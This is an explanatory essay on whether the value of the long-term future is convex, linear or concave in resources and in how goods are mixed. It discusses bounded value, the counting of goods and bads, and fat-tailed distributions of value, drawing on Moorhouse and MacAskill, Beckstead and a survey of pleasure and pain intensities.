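# Convex value, extreme futures and the worry about uniform or compromised utopias

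## What it means for value to be convex, linear or concave

Writers on ethics and the long-term future borrow the term "convex" from mathematics. Value is convex when the last steps towards some extreme add more than the first steps did, and concave when they add less. The difference affects whether humanity should devote the future to one very good thing or to several, and how much risk it should accept for an outcome far better than a merely good one. Critics of aiming for an extreme worry that the result would be a universe filled with copies of a single good, or the faithful realisation of a mistaken ideal. Critics of a compromise halfway between rival ideals fear that it would give nobody much of what they value.

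In one possible future, A, people devote all the resources they control to a single good, such as great music. In another, B, they devote none to it, and for simplicity B contains nothing else of value. A half-and-half mixture of A and B gives music half the resources for certain, while a fair coin flip between them gives either the whole of A or the whole of B. The mixture and the coin flip need not be equally good, even though music gets half the resources on average either way.

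Let x be the share of resources that goes to music, from 0 to 1, and let f(x) be the value of the resulting future. If f is linear, every extra percentage point of x adds the same amount of value. If f is convex, each point adds more than the one before it, and if f is concave, each adds less. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay on decision theory, recommends "accelerating" and "decelerating" as clearer names, and they are a good way to remember which is which. The textbook definition is slightly more general. A function f is convex if, for any two points x and y and any weight t between 0 and 1,

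f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

On the graph of a convex function, a straight line between two points on the curve never goes below the curve. For a concave function, the line never goes above it. A linear function meets both conditions, so mathematicians count it as both convex and concave, but in ethics "convex" nearly always means that the curve bends.

Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any gamble. Let X be an uncertain quantity and let E stand for the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If f is convex, then

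f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)].

In words, the value of the average is never greater than the average of the values. If f is concave, it is never smaller. With x squared as the convex case and the square root of x as the concave one, the choice between the mixture and the coin flip comes out like this:

| Value function | Mixture (x = 0.5) | Coin flip between A and B | Certain share as good as the coin flip |
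|---|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 0.71 |
| x (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √x (concave) | about 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The coin flip is worth 0.5 in every row because A is always worth 1 and B is always worth 0. Only the value of outcomes between A and B changes. The last column shows how much the function's shape matters. Someone with the convex function would choose the coin flip over a guaranteed 70% share, while someone with the concave function would choose a guaranteed 26% share over the coin flip.

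A curve can be convex over one range and concave or linear over another, so "convex" may describe only part of it. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* contains a guess that human utility is convex in resources at first, then concave, and finally linear, once a person's own surroundings are in order and altruism becomes the main motive.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used the same comparison to describe temperaments in a 2020 essay on convex and concave dispositions. Faced with two opposed approaches, people with a convex disposition want to pick one and follow it through, while people with a concave disposition look for the middle. In a conversation with the podcast host Julia Galef, recounted in the blog post *Compromise or Coin Flip?* (2021), he asked whether you would prefer a compromise between A and B or a coin flip between them. One of his convex cases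 was war, since an army does better to fight in one place than to split itself between two. Another was travel during Covid, presumably because a half-closed border causes much of the disruption of a closed one and still lets the virus in. Galef added the example of a course of antibiotics that she once stopped taking two thirds of the way through.

These examples concern instrumental value. Dividing an army is bad only because the two halves lose battles. The question in ethics is whether value is still convex or concave after we count all such effects, and intuitions about armies and antibiotics are weak evidence about that.

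### Convex in what?

We can call value convex only with respect to a particular quantity, the one on the graph's horizontal axis. If value equals x squared, its graph against x curves upwards. But if we define z as x squared and plot value against z, the graph is a straight line, even though the futures are the same.

In expected utility theory, a person who is risk-averse in money has a utility function that is concave in money, and a person who seeks risk has a convex one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). The shape of the function is defined relative to money, and dollars, like galaxies, come in units that don't depend on what anybody wants. Value has no ready-made unit, so one has to say what it would mean for one future to be twice as good as another.

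The usual answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 how to extract numbers from a ranking of gambles. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
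- Continuity: if one gamble lies between two others in the ranking, some probability mix of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble, with the same probability, into both sides of a comparison never changes which side is better.

Any ranking that meets these conditions can be reproduced by assigning each outcome a number and ordering gambles by their probability-weighted average. The conditions fix these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

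Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, apply this to whole futures. They set the value of human extinction at 0 and that of an extremely good future at 1. In the footnoted edition published by the research organisation Forethought, they explain how to value any other future F. They compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that yields the extremely good future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of F is the p at which the two are equally good. So if a 60% chance of the extremely good future, with extinction as the alternative, is better than a guarantee of F, then F is worth less than 0.6, however wonderful life in F might be.

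Everyone who accepts the four conditions is therefore risk-neutral about value itself. A coin flip between a future worth 1 and a future worth 0 is worth 0.5 by definition. A person cannot coherently say "the mixture is only a quarter as good as A, but I would still take it over a coin flip between A and extinction", because preferring the mixture to that coin flip means that, in this sense of value, it is at least half as good as A. She can still be as cautious as she likes about galaxies or shares of resources, and her value curve along those scales will then be concave.

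Some philosophers think that explaining risk aversion by a concave utility curve conflates how much a person values each additional unit of a good with how she feels about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys a second cup as much as the first but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory therefore has to represent both with a concave curve, even though the second would say that each cup matters equally to her.

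Lara Buchak's rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, accounts for the second drinker with a separate risk function r, which sets how much weight a person gives to benefits that arrive only in the luckier cases. A coin flip is worth the value of the worse outcome plus r(½) times the gap between the two outcomes. Suppose zero, one and two cups have values 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) is p squared. A coin flip between zero and two cups is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, less than the 1 that a certain cup is worth, even though value is linear in cups. Confusingly, a convex risk function like this one describes a person who avoids risk. The theory gives up the independence condition, which many decision theorists consider a plain requirement of rationality. Anyone who accepts this can be risk-averse about value itself, and the shape of their value function no longer determines which gambles they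 should take.

Not every moral view fits the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that on some views, certain pairs of outcomes can't be compared, and they set those views aside. They do include views that don't always tell people to bring about the best outcome. On such a view, a gamble can be better than a sure thing and still be wrong to take.

### Resources, mixtures and the spread of possible futures

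In arguments about the far future the word "convex" gets attached to three different things.

One curve plots the most value a civilisation could achieve against the matter, energy, space and time it controls. An agent whose utility doubles with every extra unit of resources is an extreme convex case. If ruin counts as zero, it should stake everything on any chance better than 1 in 1,024 of gaining ten more units. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the terms "superlinear", "linear" and "sublinear", which correspond roughly to convex, linear and concave but describe how value grows at very large scales.

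Value can also be plotted against the mix of goods. Total resources then stay fixed while people vary how they divide them, which is the kind of choice Buterin had in mind. A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* noticed that Buterin's usage differed from the essay's and worked out how the two connect. Suppose two equally important goods share one stock of resources, and total value is f(x) + f(1 − x), where x is the share that goes to one of them. If f(x) is x squared, giving everything to one good is worth 1 and an even split is worth 0.5. If f(x) is the square root of x, giving everything to one good is still worth 1, but an even split is worth about 1.41.

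A linear view can recommend an extreme without being convex in anything. Suppose each unit of resources yields 3 units of value when people spend it on one good and 2 when they spend it on another. An even split is then worth 2.5 per unit, and so, on average, is a coin flip between the two extremes. Spending everything on the better good is worth 3 per unit for certain.

Value can be convex in resources but concave in how they are divided. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In a simple version with two factors, each proportional to the resources spent on it, a total of R units divided evenly yields R/2 times R/2. Doubling the resources quadruples the value, so value is convex in resources. With R fixed at 1, an even division yields 0.25, while spending everything on either factor yields nothing,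 so value is concave in the mix. Someone told only that this view is "convex" therefore couldn't tell whether it favours a pure future or a mixed one.

People also call value convex when its spread over possible futures is lopsided, with most futures worth little and a few worth a great deal. Statisticians call an extreme spread of this kind fat-tailed. This is a fact about a probability distribution, and the value function may still be linear. For example, a raffle in which one ticket in a thousand wins $1,000 has a lopsided spread of prizes even for someone who values every dollar equally. Ranking the futures from worst to best and plotting value against rank can produce a convex-looking curve, but the middle-ranked future is not a mixture of the worst and the best, and the ranks shift whenever the probabilities do, for instance if many people start trying to reach the best futures.

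### Reference points for comparing futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill name several points on their scale. A best feasible future, with value 1, is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. Extinction, with value 0, means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Crossing one of these thresholds adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

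Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. It has many cultures to choose from, no war, a restored Earth and very little suffering among animals or non-biological beings, and it stays within our solar system. Much of the disagreement about convex value is about where this society belongs between 0 and 1. Anyone who places it below 0.5 holds that a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than having this society for certain. They admit that this judgement isn't intuitively obvious.

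Value is separable when each part of the world, across space and time, contributes the same amount whatever the other parts contain. Suppose instead that the total value of equally good galaxies is the square of their number. The first galaxy then adds 1 and the tenth adds 19, so a galaxy's contribution depends on how many others there are, and value is not separable. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, only linear views are separable at large scales. The claim concerns ultimate value, so a separable view is compatible with a second hospital in a small town doing less good than the first because fewer patients need it.

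### Uniform, bland and compromised futures

In *Visualizing Utopia*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky observes that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, because they lack conflict and challenge; homogeneous, because it is hard to describe a world of people who live very differently from one another; and alien, because anything far from the status quo makes many people uncomfortable. His remarks are about descriptions, and a world that is dull to read about may be a fine place to live. But dullness and sameness are also two separate complaints about the futures themselves.

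A future is uniform if it consists almost entirely of copies of one kind of life or experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future of identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing, and point out that it could lose almost all its value if diversity matters morally. A future is bland if the lives in it lack challenge, depth or intensity. A uniform future need not be bland, since every copy might be ecstatic, and a bland future can contain a thousand different cultures. In a compromised future, people with rival values have settled for something that falls well short of what each of them wanted, though it might still be varied and exciting.

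In the choice between A and B, a natural objection to the extremes is that they are uniform, and an objection to the middle is that it is a compromise. The strength of the second objection depends on how the ideals are mixed. If the followers of two ideals each take half the galaxies and build what they like there, each ideal survives intact at half the scale. But if they have to blend the ideals everywhere, each may lose whatever made it worth having.

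## How the value of a future grows with its resources

Let V(R) be the most value that people could achieve with a quantity R of matter, energy, space and time. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral views by how V grows when R is very large. On a superlinear view, the value per unit of resources, V(R)/R, rises without limit. On a linear view, this ratio approaches a constant. On a sublinear view, it falls towards zero, though V itself may still grow without limit, as the square root of R does. A view is bounded if V can never exceed some fixed amount.

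Moorhouse and MacAskill use these shapes to work out how hard it is to reach a mostly-great future, one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. Suppose that humanity survives, and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A moral view is fussy if a mostly-great future, by its standards, is then very unlikely, with a chance below 1%, say. The more likely such a future is, the more easygoing the view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think linear views are fussy, and they argue that most views with a ceiling are fussy too, even though a ceiling seems to make it possible to have enough.

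### When larger futures are disproportionately better

Moorhouse and MacAskill call superlinear views very implausible and leave them out for two reasons. Such views aren't separable, and they are "ultra-fanatical", meaning that anyone who held one would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

How strong the charge of ultra-fanaticism is depends on how steeply value rises with resources. Suppose that settling sooner would leave civilisation with 1% more resources. This gain justifies an extra extinction risk of about 1% if value is linear in resources, and about 2% if value is the square of resources. To justify a risk of 50%, value would have to grow with roughly the seventieth power of resources. A view on which every extra galaxy doubles total value does justify large risks for small proportional gains in resources, but a gently superlinear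 view doesn't, so the main objection to the gentler view has to be the loss of separability.

There is a reasonable case that value is mildly superlinear in resources. Some goods need a minimum scale: ten people can't sustain a symphony orchestra or a scientific tradition. The value of a mind might also grow faster than its size, and Moorhouse and MacAskill wonder what more complex and interconnected minds could experience. If a mind ten times the size of a human one had experiences a hundred times as good, then using the resources for ten human-sized minds to create one large mind would produce ten times as much value. The parts of a society also improve one another. A discovery in one city helps the rest, and among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible friendships, a number that roughly quadruples when n doubles, although each person has time for at most a few hundred.

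This case covers growth from small beginnings and leaves open what happens across billions of galaxies. Suppose people have found the best arrangement for R units of resources. Given 2R units, they could build it twice. If each copy adds as much value as the first, then V(2R) is at least 2V(R), and V(nR) is at least nV(R) for any whole number n. Value more than doubles only if one large arrangement is better than two smaller ones, which may not be true beyond some size.

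For example, suppose a community with r units of resources is worth r² up to r = 100, and that further members add nothing because they live too far away to take part. One unit is worth 1, and 100 units are worth 10,000. The best use of 1,000 units is ten separate communities of 100, which are worth 100,000 together, only ten times the value of 100 units. Value is therefore convex in resources up to 100 units and, apart from small bumps, linear after that.

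Distance is a good reason to expect such a limit. Light takes about 2.5 million years to get from the Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy, so the members of a civilisation that spans many galaxies could not converse or share a thought across it. In the footnotes to the Forethought edition of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that specialisation and trade might give larger civilisations increasing returns, but they assume that these returns become constant at large enough scales. The philosopher Nick Beckstead describes a related view in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). On this view, closely integrated societies may have a special kind of value, so that doubling the population of one society does relatively little good while founding a new and separate one does a great deal. Value can grow faster or more slowly than resources within a society and still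 grow linearly with the number of societies.

Someone could resist the copying argument by holding that a pattern across the whole cosmos has value of its own, even if its parts never interact. The argument also fails if similar lives add less and less value as they multiply, known as saturation, because value would then grow more slowly than resources. If value were instead superlinear at the largest scale, good futures would be even harder to reach than on a linear view. A civilisation that ideally used half the reachable galaxies would achieve half the value of ideally using them all if value is linear, but only a quarter if value is proportional to the square of resources.

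### Linear value and the size of the universe

Total utilitarianism, which measures the value of a population by its total wellbeing, is the standard example of a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could influence. On this view, if the other galaxies are not put to very good use, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way has only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

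Common-sense utopia, the free and happy society that stays inside our solar system, achieves at most about one part in 10²² of what is possible, because there are about 10²² stars within reach. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.000009 of the value of the best possible future. That is about 90 million billion times as much as a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Preferring the gamble is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up a good outcome for a tiny chance of a vastly better one.

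On a linear view, the value of a future depends on how well people use its resources as well as how many they use. A civilisation that settles 60% of the galaxies and gets 60% of the possible value from each achieves 36% of the total possible value, which is less than mostly great. If the best uses of resources yield far more value per unit than nearly all others, a future can fall short of mostly great even when people use every galaxy for something good.

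Even people who hold linear views may face diminishing returns to resources. A utilitarian might care less about filling galaxies with happiness than about a more exotic goal, such as producing infinite value. She would try the most promising methods first, so each further batch of resources would raise the chance of success by less. Or she might hope to bargain with beings who are simulating our world, or with distant civilisations she could never contact, with each side working out what the other would agree to. She would start with the best partners, so her returns would again diminish. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that her view would still be fussy, because a civilisation is unlikely to devote itself to making infinite value or bargaining with its simulators if nobody aims for that outcome.

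### Putting a ceiling on value

The gamble for a 0.001% chance is one reason people consider bounded value. A utilitarian who believes in a ceiling can still think that more happiness is always better, and so can rank outcomes that are certain exactly as an ordinary utilitarian does. As Beckstead points out, the two differ when they choose between risky options. An enormous prize can't make up for a tiny chance of winning it if value has a ceiling. It still can if value grows very slowly but without limit, which is one reason Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views that are sublinear but unbounded.

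Beckstead tested the idea that value has a ceiling by asking how much it matters that civilisation lasts longer. In a case he calls The Last Colony, life on Earth is about to end after a billion years of civilisation, and people have the chance to settle one more planet for another billion. In The Very Last Colony, they get the same chance after civilisation has spread through much of the galaxy and lasted 100 trillion years. Settling the planet seems far more important in The Last Colony, and a ceiling would explain why, but Beckstead suspects a bias. In a 1997 experiment that he describes, people preferred a programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to one that would save the same number in a camp of 250,000. A similar bias may make an extra billion years seem trivial next to 100 trillion.

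He also found a case in which a ceiling looks much worse. In The Even Greater Future, our descendants learn after 100 trillion years that they can flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If value is already close to its ceiling, those years add almost nothing, which is hard to believe. A defender of ceilings could reply that the ceiling rises with humanity's potential, but this would imply that a civilisation that stopped after 100 trillion good years had a less valuable history merely because a longer one had been available.

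These cases are about time, but Beckstead is inclined to treat time and space alike. According to special relativity, two planets too far apart to affect each other may exist at the same time in one frame of reference and one after the other in another. It would be strange if the value of having both depended on the frame.

#### A ceiling on the universe as a whole

The most natural bounded view, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, puts the ceiling on the value of the entire universe. On leading cosmological theories the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and it may be infinite. If so, it very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, and everything humanity could ever do is a tiny addition to what is already there. Over a tiny range, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line. In symbols, if X is the amount of good elsewhere and d is the amount humanity adds,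 then

f(X + d) − f(X) ≈ f′(X) × d,

where f′(X) is the slope of the curve at X.

The table shows how strong the effect is when f(x) = x/(1 + x), which rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1, and humanity could produce at most 10 units of good. It gives the value of humanity's contribution as a share of the value of all 10 units.

| Good elsewhere in the universe | Humanity adds 1 unit | Humanity adds 5 units | Humanity adds 10 units |
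|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 10,000 units | 10.01% | 50.02% | 100% |

With this ceiling on the total value of the universe, a tenth of what humanity could produce is worth more than half as much as all of it if the universe is otherwise empty. If the universe already contains a great deal elsewhere, a tenth is worth almost exactly a tenth as much, so somebody who accepts the ceiling should rank gambles over humanity's future nearly as a linear view does. A crowded universe also makes convex value nearly linear. Suppose the value of the universe is the square of the amount of good in it, and humanity adds an amount d to the amount X that exists elsewhere. Humanity then increases the total value by 2Xd + d², and the second term hardly matters when X is much larger than d.

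This argument works only if we are very confident that the universe is crowded. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it contains nothing else of value. With the function above, 10 units are worth about 0.91 if humanity is alone and about 0.0000001 if there are 10,000 units elsewhere. Nearly all of the expected value of humanity's contribution then comes from the unlikely case in which humanity is alone, where the curve is strongly concave. The crowded case begins to dominate only if the chance of being alone falls below roughly one in ten million. So unless we can practically rule out a nearly empty universe, a low ceiling on the value of the whole universe may support common-sense judgements about gambles after all.

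#### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

A more direct way to keep the curve concave is to apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. The value of our future is then f(d) rather than f(X + d) − f(X), and the first row of the table applies however many aliens there are.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. Roughly, one gamble dominates another if its chance of reaching any given level of value is at least as high, and for some levels higher. Suppose a fair coin toss has already determined whether aliens produce 10 units of good or none, but we don't know the result. With a cautious plan, humanity adds 5 units either way, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15. With a bolder plan, humanity adds 15 units if the aliens produce none and nothing if they produce 10, so the universe ends up with 15 or 10. For the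 universe as a whole, the bolder plan dominates, because both plans give a 50% chance of 15 units, and otherwise the bolder plan gives 10 units and the cautious one gives 5. But if we apply x/(1 + x) to humanity's own contribution, the cautious plan scores 0.83 and the bolder one about 0.47. The view therefore favors the cautious plan, which is awkward for anyone who wants the universe to go well and doesn't mind who is responsible.

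The ceiling also has to be low. If getting near it takes the resources of a trillion universes, everything within reach lies on the early, almost straight part of the curve. With a low ceiling, humanity can waste most of its resources and still come close to it. A civilisation that gets 1% of the possible good from each star loses 99% of the value on a linear view, but with 10²² stars it may lose almost nothing on a view with a low ceiling.

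### Counting goods and bads

So far every unit has been good. A real future will contain some bad things as well, and a bounded view needs a rule for combining the two. Forethought's text distinguishes separate from joint aggregation. With separate counting, we add up the goods and apply the bounded function to them, do the same for the bads, and then combine the two results. With joint counting, we subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the function once. If g is the quantity of goods and b the quantity of bads, in units that cancel one for one, the totals are

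separate: v(g) + v(−b)

joint: v(g − b).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future of 10 goods and 1 bad with a future of 5 goods and no bads. Suppose x goods have value v(x) = x/(1 + x) and x bads have value −v(x), so that one bad is worth −0.5.

| Future | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | v(9) = 0.90 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.83 | 0.83 |

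Both methods give the future without bads the same value, but they rank the futures differently. With separate counting, the value of the 10 goods is close to its ceiling, while the single bad counts at nearly full strength because it is the first one. With joint counting, the bad only cancels the tenth good, which was worth less than 0.01. In general, joint counting gives a mixed future a higher score than separate counting does whenever the bads would do more harm on their own than the goods they cancel add at the top of the curve.

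#### Why separate counting makes tiny harms ruinous

Suppose common-sense utopia is mostly great, so that one star system full of good things gets at least halfway to the ceiling of 1. Suppose also that goods and bads are symmetrical, so that one star system full of equally intense bad things gets at least halfway to the floor of −1. If a civilisation across all 10²² reachable stars uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, the goods are worth almost 1, but the bads amount to one star system and are worth −0.5 or less. The total is less than 0.5, so this future isn't mostly great. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

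If the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good, an even smaller share of bads has the same effect. There may also be no limit to how bad a future can be, since it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it larger or its suffering more intense. On views like these, a future can do well without a large number of goods, but only if it contains almost no bads.

How serious this problem is depends partly on what counts as one bad. If we add up whole lives, a happy life that includes a week of toothache is a good, and an advanced civilisation might have no bads for long stretches. If we add up moments, the week of toothache is a bad, as is every other pain in the universe, and no realistic civilisation across 10²² stars could keep the total low enough. So a defender of separate counting has a reason to count whole lives, but even then one star system of miserable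 people would be enough to recreate the problem.

Beckstead found another problem with separate counting. Once the goods are near their ceiling, a new colony can add almost no value, but an unforeseen plague there, for instance, could still do harm. Suppose civilisation has produced 1,000 goods and no bads, and a new colony has a 99% chance of adding 100 goods and a 1% chance of adding one bad. With the function above, the expected loss is more than fifty times the expected gain. On this view, people should refuse to found the colony despite its superb prospects.

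#### Why joint counting lets a small change tip the scale

Joint counting avoids these results but has strange ones of its own. Suppose that at small scales N goods balance one bad, and that common-sense utopia is a eutopia. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods then has a net amount of zero, so it is worth as much as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the net amount to one common-sense utopia, which makes the whole future a eutopia even though it still contains a million galaxies of bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this problem scale tipping. It arises because the curve is steep near a net total of zero, however large the quantities of goods and bads are.

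The difficulty at the top of the curve is that even large changes barely affect value. If a civilisation with a net total of 1,000 goods adds 100 bads, its value falls only from 0.999 to 0.9989. Beckstead rejects this kind of joint ceiling on goods and bads because filling any future period with great suffering should make things significantly worse, even after a very good history.

One possible fix is to multiply the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives by a bounded function of how many people there are. One happy solar system barely changes the average across millions of galaxies, so it no longer has an outsized effect on the total value. But the value of a new population would still depend on everyone else, and, at least in a crowded universe, the view would be easygoing only if the ceiling again applied to humanity's contribution. The view might also be fussy about how happy the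 average life is.

If value has a floor and the world is already close to it, separate counting can favour adding any amount of further suffering in return for a few more goods. Joint counting can favour a coin flip between vastly more suffering and just enough good to make up for what is already there. If value has no floor, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a very likely good one. Suppose the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 and the best is worth 1. A chance of only about 1 in 10,000 of the worst future then makes humanity's survival worse than extinction, even if everything else goes perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that survival might still be better if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and make an even worse future more likely.

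### Is common-sense utopia most of the way there?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. They argue that an easygoing view must have a low ceiling on value, apply it to humanity's own contribution, and count goods and bads jointly. They think each requirement has serious problems, and that a view meeting all three isn't very plausible. The possibility that humanity is alone weakens the case for the second requirement, since a ceiling on the value of the whole universe might be enough, but the problems with counting goods and bads jointly remain.

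The opposing intuition is that a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, living in freedom and at peace on a restored Earth, seems to be most of the way to the best that could happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill feel this intuition too, and they admit that it seems bizarre to rank a very slim chance of eutopia above a guarantee of such a society. But they offer reasons to distrust the intuition. People often think their lives would be nearly ideal if they had some particular thing, then get it and find plenty of room for improvement. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might likewise find that we had overestimated how close their society was to ideal. Or they might not notice what was missing, because people in a small society need not feel the absence of those who were never born.

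Trouble with large numbers may also explain the intuition, as the experiment with the refugee camps suggests. We can test this with smaller numbers by comparing a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of an equally good society 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view the gamble is worth twice as much, but the guarantee still looks much better, even though twenty is an easy number to grasp. Perhaps the gamble looks bad because extinction would kill everyone now alive, which has little to do with how value grows. But the guarantee keeps most of its appeal if we imagine the extinction happening a few centuries from now. So the intuition isn't simply a mistake about astronomical quantities, and it is some evidence that value is concave even between one solar system and twenty.

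Accepting it doesn't mean treating the rest of the universe as worthless. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, people should give it up for a 90% chance of a best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Views on the fussy side of the line also differ in what they recommend. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.45 on one view and one part in 10²² on another. It isn't mostly great on either view. But on the first, people should give it up only for a better than 45% chance of a best feasible future, while on the second almost any chance would be enough.

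## Why a few futures might hold most of the value

Even if value is linear in resources, humanity could settle every star within reach and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have had. This could happen in two ways. First, the best use of a star might be thousands of times better than most other uses, so a civilisation with slightly different tastes would miss nearly all of the possible value. Second, a good future might need several qualities at once, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and lose most of its value if it lacked one of them.

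### Fat tails in value per unit of resources

In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill give wealth, city size, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers as examples, and they think the value people can get from a unit of resources probably follows the same pattern. If one of a thousand ways to use a star yields 1,000 units of value and each of the others yields 1, a civilisation that divides its stars evenly among all thousand uses gets about 2 units per star, or 0.2% of what it could have had.

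They believe that consumer goods already differ in this way in value for money, though they offer no figures. They cite an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the same point about health programmes in poor countries. Both comparisons are between means to an end. One health programme can be far more cost-effective than another because its drug is cheaper, even if a year of healthy life is worth the same in both. A future civilisation could also choose bad means to good ends, but a very advanced one would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The harder question is whether some ends are thousands of times more valuable than others for the same resources.

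Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) states the claim precisely under the name Extremity of the Best. It concerns the ways in which future people are likely to use resources, and counts a use as one of the top ones if it is at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best is true if the uses that have positive value but fall below the top are on average less than a thousandth as valuable, per unit of resources, as the very best uses. The definition is limited to likely uses because people don't arrange matter at random. They make many cars, for example, though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car. So the fact that almost every possible arrangement is worthless doesn't show that Extremity of the Best is true.

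We know a little about the distribution of likely uses. Some will be harmful. Physics sets an upper limit, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation and so, perhaps, only so much experience. Some people will try to do as much good as possible, which should add some probability at the very top. But none of this determines how fat the tail is, and small differences in its fatness matter a great deal. In a lognormal distribution, a common fat-tailed shape, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times the median, and if it is 3, more than 10,000 times.

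Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty helps their case. Someone who is unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should average the fat-tailed possibility with the thin-tailed one. The average will also have a fat tail, because far enough out the thin-tailed distribution contributes almost nothing. This is correct, but it leaves open how much of the total is in the tail. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the tail is fat should expect extreme uses to be about a hundred times rarer than someone who is certain of it would. Whether those uses still account for most of the value depends on how extreme they are.

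### Reports of extreme experiences

Most of the evidence about ends concerns pleasure and pain. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky supposedly said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt before an epileptic seizure seemed worth ten years of life. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, traces a version of this remark to Prince Myshkin, a character in *The Idiot* who probably voiced Dostoevsky's own experience. Taken literally, trading ten years for ten seconds would mean the bliss was about 30 million times as good per second as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade.

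Gómez-Emilsson also ran a survey in 2019. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) analysed it in more detail in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* to test whether the pleasures and pains people can feel differ in intensity by a factor of at least 100. Participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, received $1.75 to name their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, score each from 0 to 10, and estimate how many times more intense the top experience was than the runner-up. Falling in love and the birth of a child were the most common pleasures, and a father's death was the most common pain.

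Gómez-Emilsson and Percy received 110 responses and excluded 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't serious, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. They then removed ambiguous and inconsistent answers, along with ratios of 100 or more, leaving 77 estimates each for pleasure and pain. The median ratio was 2 for both. The middle half of the estimates ran from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain. The 2023 paper describes the participants as highly educated, with a master's qualification. But according to the 2019 report, "Masters" was a status that Mechanical Turk gave to workers with a good record, and the survey required it for only 90 of the 110 responses.

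If each step down the ranking halves the intensity, six or seven steps are enough to cover a factor of 100. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore think the true range must be at least that wide. But the steps usually get smaller further down a ranking. In a country where the largest city has twice the population of the second, three times that of the third, and so on, the tenth city is only 10% larger than the eleventh, and it takes a hundred cities to cover a factor of 100. People may well have had a hundred experiences worth ranking, but we can't tell from a survey about the top two how quickly intensity falls below those.

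They also simulated people who draw 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution. For pleasure, the lognormal version matched the survey better in every case. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compares the shapes of the distributions, not the size of the ratios. The largest estimate for pleasure was 99, against a median of 2, and a few such answers strongly affect the rescaled shape.

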